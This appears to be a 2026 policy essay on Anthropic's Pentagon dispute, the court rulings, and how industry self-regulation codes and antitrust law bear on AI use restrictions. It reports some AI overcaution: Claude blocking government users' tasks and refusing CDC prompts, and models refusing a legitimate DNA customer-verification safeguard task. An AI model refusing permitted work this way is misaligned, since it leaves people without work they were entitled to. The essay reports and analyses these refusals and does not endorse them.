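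A request like this matters because a provider could keep a ban on mass surveillance in the contract and still supply a model trained to refuse almost nothing. The provider may not be able to see how the military uses the model, so the model's refusal might be the only thing that stops a forbidden use.

Claude's refusals had already annoyed government users. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the appeals court remarked that limits built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

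### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law has its own route for appeals. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the first label on 26 March. Her injunction still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude or switch to other providers. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the second label while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war.

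On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law aimed at adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The government's own behaviour weakened its case. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on contract language. Officials were also discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", but not to impose broad penalties on one it disliked.

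The D.C. Circuit upheld the second label on 25 September by two to one. The 2018 law has a broader definition of supply-chain risk, which covers attempts to "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the definition requires no bad motive. It "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," he said in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

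The two courts applied different statutes, so they could both be right about the law, but they disagree about why the government acted. Both relied on the order of events to judge its motive. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of the opinion. Lin pointed out that the two restrictions had been in force for two years without trouble, that private negotiations stayed polite, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

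Katsas and Lin differ on whether the government punished Anthropic for a use restriction or for the publicity. If Lin is right that it was the publicity, a provider would be in an awkward position, because publicity also won Anthropic new customers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

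### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon has a reasonable case for not wanting to depend on a supplier that may object to how its product is used. The America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government, which it summarises in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to voters, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Katsas also took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

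Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record connected the incident to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took it as a sign that Anthropic might cut the military off. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before it applied the label that the company had no objection to that use.

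The Pentagon first said that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company can't reach a model once the military has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic could change the next version before delivery. The D.C. Circuit accepted this argument because the Pentagon can't keep using an old model forever.

Every developer decides how its next model behaves, and testing may not reveal everything. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. I think the argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to use several suppliers and to prefer ones that share its view of the job. It is harder to judge whether the argument justifies excluding Claude from contractors' work on military systems. Katsas thought the Pentagon could exclude Claude from that work entirely rather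 than check each contractor's use one by one. I can't see how the argument justifies stopping contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's post did.

### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reported Michael's claim that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster.

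Michael had an obvious interest in saying so. The comparison may also be unfair, because the Pentagon had probably stopped installing new versions of Claude. One official told Vincent that Claude did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. That official blamed the government's software, which didn't allow AI agents, rather than the replacement models.

Even so, the Pentagon had relied on one model for its classified work and replaced it for nearly all of that work in just over six months. Anthropic's head start did not protect it for long, because the Pentagon could approve other models whenever it chose. Michael now thinks depending on a single model is a mistake whatever the supplier's terms, so Anthropic would probably have lost some of this work anyway.

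Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, was harder to replace. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it within weeks. Although the government called Anthropic a threat, the agencies apparently used Mythos because no other company offered an equivalent.

By the tests in the first section, Anthropic's two restrictions kept their wording and scope but now apply to almost none of the military use they were meant to cover. Whether they still protect anyone from the Pentagon depends largely on the terms OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted. The government had not released Google's and xAI's contracts for classified networks when Biddle wrote in September.

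### How consumers reacted

On Saturday 28 February, the day after Anthropic's refusal became a national story, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before, and Claude reached first place in Apple's US app store. The figures come from *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower.

| Change from the day before | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February |
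|---|---|---|
| Claude, US downloads | +37% | +51% |
| Claude, subscription revenue in the app | +28% | +25% |
| Claude, US daily users | +12% | +5% |
| ChatGPT, US downloads | +14% | −13% |

Together, the two rises doubled Claude's downloads in two days, and its in-app revenue rose by 60%. People were paying, so this was more than a protest vote. Most had presumably never read Anthropic's military terms, which didn't apply to them. They learned about the restrictions from the news and rewarded Anthropic for them, as an informed minority of customers who read contracts would.

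The effect on OpenAI was smaller than the uninstall figure suggests. ChatGPT's American daily users fell by 13% that Saturday, but Lee estimated that they were only 2% below the previous week, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. A 2% loss is far below the 18.6% that would make dropping a restriction unprofitable in the worked example, although the 18.6% assumes a monitoring cost that these restrictions didn't have. OpenAI had also announced its own red lines, so customers were reacting partly to the deal's timing and politics. Some who left cited a large donation by OpenAI's president to a pro-Trump campaign group.

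ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times larger than Claude's, so a 27% rise in Claude's daily users over three days equaled roughly half a percent of ChatGPT's audience. Claude was also growing before the dispute. It climbed from 124th in the app store in late January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February. A new feature that let users import another chatbot's memory of them may also have made switching easier.

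Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, too early to show whether the new users stayed or renewed their subscriptions. Anthropic's success later in the year isn't conclusive evidence that they did, because the company released better models and was already selling well to businesses. The surge shows that a well-publicised restriction can attract customers for a few days, but it is much weaker evidence that a provider could rely on them for its revenue.

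### Separating the lost contract from the punishment

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. To replace that revenue, Anthropic would need about 417,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month for a full year. That is a lot of people to attract by refusing a military contract clause, but it isn't impossible for a well-known chatbot.

Anthropic told the court that if all the government's measures against it stood, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone. Replacing even $2 billion would take more than eight million subscribers. Over 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the label the government had given it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and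 Drug Administration.

These are a litigant's estimates, and the March injunction limited the damage. But even if the figures are several times too high, the punishment would still outweigh the lost contract. Anthropic could withstand losing this customer to ordinary competition, and most of the danger to the company came from the government's power to frighten its other customers.

Anthropic knew about the threat before it refused, so it kept the restrictions even though it could expect to lose much more than the contract. This is some evidence that owners who care about a harm will pay to prevent it while they can afford to. The case may not generalize well to other providers, because Amodei had written about these two uses at length, and giving in under a deadline would probably have damaged the company's standing with its own researchers.

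The label may matter most to companies outside the dispute. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, quotes her point that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

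On that reading, a provider that sells to the Pentagon is safer with a restriction it can't enforce than with one it can enforce. If the full court adopts Henderson's narrower definition instead, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy from a strict provider, but it would have to treat that provider like any other supplier whose terms it didn't like.

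## Industry codes that broke down

Anthropic had no agreement with its rivals that they would all keep its two restrictions, so OpenAI, Google and xAI could take over the Pentagon's work. Firms in other industries have tried to prevent this kind of undercutting by adopting self-regulation codes, which are shared rules that the law does not require. Four American codes lasted for decades and then collapsed. Antitrust cases helped end two of them, and antitrust law also limits what AI companies may agree to today.

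### Distillers and broadcast advertising

American distillers kept their advertising off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948. The Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* describes the radio ban as a concession to people angered by the repeal of Prohibition. The distillers' trade association had no serious penalty for members that broke the rule. The television networks did most of the enforcement by refusing liquor commercials.

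The ban cost distillers more and more, because brewers and winemakers could advertise freely while sales of spirits fell. In March 1996 Seagram, one of the largest distillers, showed a commercial for Crown Royal whisky during a little-watched equestrian event on cable, and in June it ran the same commercial on an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas. Seagram complained that the ban penalised spirits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996). The public hardly reacted, and the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* reported that the company received about 100 calls, with mixed opinions.

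The Distilled Spirits Council dropped its voluntary ban on liquor commercials on 7 November 1996, eight months after the cable commercial. Representative Joe Kennedy had proposed a law against such commercials, and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission criticised them, but Congress never passed a legal ban.

The networks held out much longer than the distillers. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox still refused liquor commercials, so Seagram bought time on independent stations in smaller markets. NBC announced in December 2001 that it would accept them, then reversed its decision three months later under political pressure. Refusing liquor commercials cost the networks relatively little because they earned most of their money from other advertisers and had more to fear from Congress.

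The council still has a code on what liquor advertisements may contain. Its review board can only urge an advertiser to change or withdraw an advertisement, yet the Distilled Spirits Council's *Semi-Annual Code Report* (2018) claims that members have always complied. If that is accurate, a code can work without penalties when each decision requires a member to give up only one advertisement, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up television altogether.

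### The film Production Code

Hollywood's studios adopted the Production Code in 1930, partly to prevent government censorship. It restricted how films could show sex, crime and religion. The studios began enforcing it seriously in 1934, when Catholic groups threatened a boycott. Every script and finished film then needed approval from the Production Code Administration, and a company that released a film without its seal faced a $25,000 fine.

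The studios' cinemas mattered more than the fine. Five large studios had a stake in only about 17% of American cinemas, but these included at least 70% of the first-run cinemas in cities of more than 100,000 people. An independent producer without a seal could not reach the audiences whose tickets paid for a film. Members gave up some profitable stories and spent money rewriting others, but so did their main competitors.

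The Supreme Court's 1948 antitrust decision in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* led the studios to sell their cinemas. The new owners could choose their own films. They also needed customers, because weekly attendance roughly halved in the decade after 1946 as Americans bought televisions. Foreign films offered material that the code forbade, and art-house cinemas showed them without a seal.

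The director Otto Preminger tested the code in 1953 with *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy that was denied a seal for its casual talk of seduction. United Artists released it anyway and made money. United Artists owned no cinemas and produced few films of its own, so it had little to lose by offending the other studios.

The code also became less useful as a voluntary substitute for government censorship in 1952, when the Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to films and made such censorship less likely. The studios loosened the code several times and replaced it with age ratings in 1968, 15 years after Preminger's film.

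### The Comics Code

Comic-book publishers wrote their code in 1954, after Senate hearings on whether horror and crime comics encouraged delinquency. Their association reviewed comics before printing and gave a seal to those that passed. The code banned vampires and the use of "horror" or "terror" in titles. Wholesalers enforced it by refusing to carry most comics without the seal, so publishers that ignored it usually could not reach newsstands.

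Some publishers lost their main products. David Hajdu estimates in *The Ten-Cent Plague* (2008) that the number of titles fell from about 650 in 1954 to about 250 in 1956. Television and trouble among the wholesalers probably caused part of the decline. Dell, then the largest publisher, never joined, and wholesalers carried its mild comics anyway.

The code's coverage had gaps from the start. *Mad* became a magazine in 1955, which put it outside the rules for comic books, and horror magazines avoided the rules the same way in the 1960s. In 1971, a government department asked Marvel for a Spider-Man story about drug abuse, and Marvel published it without the seal. The association relaxed the code in response.

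The larger change came from specialist comic shops, which began buying directly from publishers in the early 1970s. The shops didn't care about the seal, and their adult customers often preferred comics that couldn't have earned it. By the late 1980s these shops sold most American comics. Marvel left the code in 2001, and DC and Archie, the last major members, left in 2011. The code had lasted for years after it stopped restricting much, because a publisher could submit its children's titles and sell the others through the shops.

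### The Television Code

Broadcasters adopted *The Television Code* in 1952. The first edition, published by the National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters, covered children's programmes, news, religion and medical advertising, and limited commercial time. Most commercial stations eventually subscribed. The association could withdraw a station's right to display the code's seal but had no power over the station's licence.

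The limits on commercials closely parallel a use restriction that protects third parties. A station's customers are its advertisers, but the limits protected viewers, who paid nothing. Late versions of the code allowed a network affiliate about nine and a half minutes of commercials and announcements per prime-time hour, so one extra minute would have given it over 10% more time to sell. The Department of Justice put the networks' 1977 advertising revenue at more than $3.2 billion.

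But the limits may have made broadcasters richer. Suppose every station sells 10% less advertising time and the shortage raises the price by 15%. Revenue rises by 3.5%, because 0.9 × 1.15 is 1.035. Stations would have to cut back together to get this gain, because one station could not raise the price much by selling less time.

The Department of Justice sued the National Association of Broadcasters in June 1979 over its limits on the minutes of commercials per hour and the number of commercials, among other rules (Greene, 1982, *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*). In March 1982, Judge Greene ruled against one of these rules, which barred advertisers from promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute. A small company that wanted to mention two products in 30 seconds had to buy more time than it needed. Greene left the limits on total commercial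 time for trial because their effect on supply and prices was still in dispute.

The association settled before trial, ending the advertising rules, and abandoned the whole code in January 1983, three and a half years after the government sued. Although the government had not challenged the programme standards, the rules that protected children disappeared along with the ones that raised prices. The code had also barred liquor commercials, and after it ended, the networks were the only outside support for the distillers' own ban.

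### What antitrust law says about common terms

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreed limits on output, as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification.

An agreement on contract terms can break the law even if the terms are good. Patterson (2010) points out in *Standardization of Standard-Form Contracts* that sellers who agree on terms stop competing on them, so customers who would have preferred another reasonable term can't get it. A common contract does make prices easier to compare, but a group that sets its own rules may be tempted to write ones that exclude competitors.

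Under US antitrust law, good intentions do not excuse an agreement that restricts competition, and safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended an ethics rule that stopped engineers from discussing price until a client had chosen one of them. It argued that competitive bidding would produce cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court did not ask whether that was true. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so only Congress could make an exception.

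Felstead thinks a court might treat AI companies more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. That argument may not persuade a judge, since a bridge collapse can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

### What AI providers could agree today

A company can copy a rival's acceptable use policy from its website without making any agreement with that rival. The risk starts when competitors promise each other not to sell certain things. The table is a rough guide. Its rows on pausing follow Felstead, and the others apply the general rules to arrangements that providers might want.

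| Arrangement | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each provider sets its own restrictions, even if they match | Low |
| Providers share technical signs of attacks and each decides how to respond | Low, though lawyers remain cautious |
| Providers write a voluntary testing standard that any company may use | Moderate; rule of reason |
| Each provider contracts with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Uncertain |
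| Providers agree to refuse a lawful use or to ban the same customers | High |
| Providers agree to pause development together | High; possibly illegal *per se* |
| Providers agree on prices | Illegal *per se* |

Even a joint ban on customers who break the law is legally risky. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dressmakers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the boycott would be unlawful even if the copying were illegal. AI companies are therefore safer sharing facts about an abusive account than agreeing to close it everywhere.

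In practice, companies stay well inside these limits. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The members compete with one another but share a commercial interest in stopping this kind of copying. If their lawyers hesitate over that, they are unlikely to approve a joint rule against surveillance customers. The federal agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, which left lawyers with less to rely on.

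Private plaintiffs can also sue and win triple damages. In September 2026, after Amodei called in an essay for companies to slow AI development together and the heads of three rivals publicly agreed, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Their complaint also cites the July statement by AI companies' employees about competitive pressure. The suit may fail, since agreeing with an essay is not a binding commitment, but it shows that even public support for cooperation can bring companies legal costs.

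### Proposals for an exemption

Antitrust law raised a similar doubt about cybersecurity. In 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that the law should not stop companies from sharing information about attacks, but this didn't protect companies from private lawsuits, so Congress exempted such sharing in 2015.

Supporters of an AI exemption want to repeat this. In July 2026 U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), with a matching bill in the House. The bill would let companies share information about six kinds of risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of control over an AI system, and theft by hostile countries. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release or use of a model to reduce those risks.

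Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before starting a joint limit. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the action had another purpose. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement that would increase the risks. The notices would stay secret, so customers and researchers might not learn that providers had agreed on a restriction.

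The bill would protect a shared ban on designing biological weapons, but each provider would lose few customers from such a ban anyway. It would not obviously cover joint bans on domestic surveillance, targeted political messages or erotica, which would lose them more customers. The bill would be more useful for safety conditions, because a provider that delays a release alone loses sales to its rivals, and the bill would let several providers delay together.

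Just Security's article argues that these safeguards make abuse very unlikely. Its authors work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that request new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would spare existing companies from competing.

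Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a planned agreement. The letters often take months, and a favourable one does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

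Guidance would probably be enough to let companies share threat information and write common tests. A joint refusal to sell for a lawful purpose would need an exemption or, as Felstead prefers, a law that imposes the restriction directly. Companies obeying such a law would not be conspiring.

### Responsible Care

A code can also remain formally in place but achieve little. The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to commit to its safety and environmental principles. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections, and the association did not expel members for failing to follow the principles.

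King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code. They used government records of toxic emissions to follow about 3,600 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Members of Responsible Care improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

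Companies choose whether to join, so members might have done worse for reasons unrelated to the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used plant data from 1988 to 2001 to try to separate the effect of membership from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. That estimate depends on their statistical method of adjusting for those differences, but neither study gives any sign that the programme reduced pollution.

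Companies may have joined Responsible Care for protection. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, found that heavier polluters were more likely to join. This is adverse selection, in which the firms with the most to hide are the most eager to get a label. It resembles Akerlof's market for used cars, except that here the label itself attracts the worst sellers.

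### Privacy seals

TRUSTe, an American company, sold a seal to websites that met its privacy standards. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million popular ones, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites, tested their downloads, and gave them email addresses to see whether spam followed.

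| | Share of sites rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 5.4% |
| Without it | 2.5% |

Visitors who looked for the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to land on a bad site. The gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. Sites with a competing seal, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly safer than average. The ratings measured spam and harmful software, whereas TRUSTe certified privacy practices, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still get a bad rating, though few visitors would have known the difference.

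TRUSTe also did less checking than it promised. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had skipped the annual review of certified sites more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. Each review cost TRUSTe money and might have lost it a paying customer, just as failing a car's emissions test could lose a New York garage a customer.

### Why AI codes would be vulnerable

Three of the four codes depended on someone who controlled the main route to customers and would close it to anyone who broke the code. Those codes weakened once another route opened. The fourth, the Television Code, had no such enforcer and ended because the government sued.

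| Code | Who could block a defector | Route around the block | Time to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillers' ban | Television networks | Cable and independent stations | 8 months from Seagram's first commercial |
| Production Code | Studios that owned cinemas | Independent cinemas | 15 years from *The Moon Is Blue* |
| Comics Code | Wholesalers | Specialist comic shops | About 40 years from Marvel's drug story |
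| Television Code | Nobody | None needed | 3½ years from the government's lawsuit |

Cloud companies and marketplaces are the nearest thing AI has to the comics wholesalers. They could refuse to carry models whose developers or hosts don't enforce certain restrictions. However, a way around such a code already exists, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere. Comic shops took more than a decade to become a serious alternative to the wholesalers. A marketplace that refused a model would also lose business to one that carried it, whereas the television networks had plenty of other advertisers when they turned one away.

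The company most likely to abandon an industry code is one the others can't punish. Seagram was large, but the distillers' association had no way to punish it. A small inference host would also be hard to punish because it doesn't need the goodwill of OpenAI or Google, and it could gain customers by advertising that it had left their code. In the two-provider game, the threat of a rival's response helps keep a restriction in place, but the host has no strict customers to lose to its rivals.

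A code for AI companies could also suffer from adverse selection if it were easy to join. A host that tolerated fraud would gain the most from a "responsible AI" badge, since large companies with well-known brands can attract cautious customers without one. Many of those customers could not tell that the badge meant nothing.

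## Industry codes that lasted or became law

The liquor, film, comics and television codes ended after companies found ways around them or the government sued. Three other industry codes have survived. American nuclear operators have inspected one another since 1979, Swiss banks have followed common rules on identifying customers since 1977, and many companies that make custom DNA have screened orders under a shared protocol since 2009. The DNA companies most resemble AI providers, because they compete on price and pay to turn away dangerous customers.

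### Nuclear power operators

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that a panel set up by President Carter recommended a new industry body, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979.

INPO writes performance standards and sends teams to check each plant against them. Other utilities lend it some of the inspectors. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, has said companies act on the results partly because of the numerical grades, blunt language, pressure from the rest of the industry and the effect on insurance rates. INPO keeps its grades confidential, which makes it easier for a plant's staff to be candid but means the public can't check the grades.

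GAO, the US government's audit office, found in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. Much of INPO's power comes from the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that requires every reactor owner to help pay for an accident if the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance. Devanney, a commentator who has little respect for the government regulator, argues that this made the utilities insure one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

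The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants, fines their owners and can close plants. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting the problem fixed. After the shutdown, INPO sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism seems to have had much more effect once the plant was earning nothing.

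*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) treats the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the nuclear utilities' shared fate. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the utilities supported INPO because they recognised that the conduct of any one of them affected them all.

The industry's record improved. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a typical American reactor went from about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s to about 91% later, and from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so the improvement can't be attributed to INPO alone.

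Safety was also profitable, because a reactor that rarely shuts down sells more electricity. And in 1979 most utilities were local monopolies and states set their prices, so a careful operator didn't risk losing customers to a cheaper rival. An AI provider that enforces a ban on surveillance has neither advantage.

### Swiss banks

In 1977 a scandal involving Italian money hidden from the tax authorities broke at the Chiasso branch of Crédit Suisse, near the Italian border. Time's *Banking Suicide in Switzerland* described a month of disclosures that implicated the branch's executives in illegal dealings. The Swiss National Bank and the Swiss Bankers Association responded that year with a code of conduct known as the CDB.

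Banks that sign the CDB must identify their customers and find out who really owns the money in an account. They must not actively help customers evade tax or illegally move capital out of a country. The Swiss Bankers Association's *CDB 20* (2018) lists preserving "the good name of the Swiss financial centre" as its first aim.

Auditors check whether banks comply, investigators look into suspected violations, and a supervisory board can fine a bank up to 10 million Swiss francs. The board uses its powers, though not often. CDBF's *Agreement on the Swiss banks' code of conduct* reports 44 decisions from 2017 to 2021, or about nine a year among more than 200 banks.

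Critics think the code achieved little on its own. *Anti-money laundering*, by the Swiss campaign group Public Eye, says that banks kept taking questionable clients and that the government acted only after three more scandals. The CDB banned only active help with tax evasion, so a bank could still hold money that a foreign client had never declared. This made the code easier to keep, because banks didn't have to give up their most profitable business.

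Switzerland's Money Laundering Act came into force in April 1998, and a revised CDB followed in July, according to Secretan Troyanov's *Recent Developments in the Prevention of Money Laundering in Switzerland* (1998). The financial regulator's rules now refer banks to the code for the details of identifying a customer, and the banks normally revise it every five years (Swiss Bankers Association, 2020, *Commentary on the CDB 20*). A bank that left the CDB would still have to satisfy the regulator, so leaving would save it very little.

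### Gene synthesis companies

Gene synthesis companies make custom DNA that laboratories order online. Most customers are doing ordinary research, but someone could order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to buy a short fragment of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London.

According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), seven companies formed a consortium that summer, partly to head off badly designed laws, but it relied on volunteers and became inactive. Five German companies formed another consortium and drafted a code under which software compared each order with a public database of known sequences. A human expert then judged whether the closest match was worrying.

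Expert review of orders was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper method in which software would check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, with no human review. Critics said this was weaker than what many companies already did, and Nature called the dispute a "standards war". GeneArt and DNA2.0 withdrew the proposal within about two months.

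That November the two large companies joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required human review. Competition had pushed the two towards a cheaper standard, but they gave it up before any law required them to. The US government was already preparing guidance, however, and published its draft eight days after the IGSC's launch.

IGSC members agreed to check every order against a database of regulated pathogens and at least one public database. An expert reviews any match and accepts the order, refuses it, or asks the customer for more information. Members also check customers' names against official watchlists and keep their screening records for eight years. Since 2024 they have agreed not to sell DNA from regulated pathogens to resellers who won't identify the final user. AI providers face a similar problem when a marketplace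 resells access to their models.

### What screening costs

Software does most of the work cheaply, and people are the main expense. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, cite estimates for gene-length orders:

| | Average across all orders | When software flags the order |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the sequence | £0.10 | £0.53 |
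| Checking the customer | £0.95 | £73 |

If nearly all of the spending on customer checks came from flagged orders, these figures would imply that software flags about 1.3% of orders.

An average screening cost of £1.05 is trivial on a £100 order but about 5% of a £20 one. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* makes the point that the disadvantage of screening DNA orders grows as prices fall. The same is true of monitoring AI models as they get cheaper.

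Sellers of long or complicated sequences can absorb the cost of screening more easily. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, say that screening is a small part of these companies' costs. They also say that about four large companies control much of the market for bulk orders, where they compete fiercely but can spread the cost of screening over many customers. Two of the three authors work for an advocacy group that supports mandatory screening, so they have some reason to play down its cost.

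AI could make the human part of customer checks cheaper. Acelas and colleagues gave models and human experts the same 41 customer profiles to check. The best model was right about 90% of the time and the humans 89%. Each check cost $1.18 with the model, including a human's final decision, and $14.04 with the human experts. The researchers had to leave out some leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic because they often refused the task, citing biosecurity, even though the checks are themselves a safeguard against misuse.

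### The companies outside the consortium

The trade publication GEN reported in 2009 that the IGSC's five founders made 80% of all synthesised genes. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. But EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that the IGSC tested a company's screening only when the company joined.

Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened. A buyer who wants something dangerous needs only one seller that doesn't screen, so covering 80% of orders could prevent much less than 80% of the harm. Joshua Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, hope that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want suppliers to limit what they disclose, so that bad actors can't easily tell which ones are lax. But limiting disclosure makes it harder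 for rivals and customers to check whether a company is keeping its promises.

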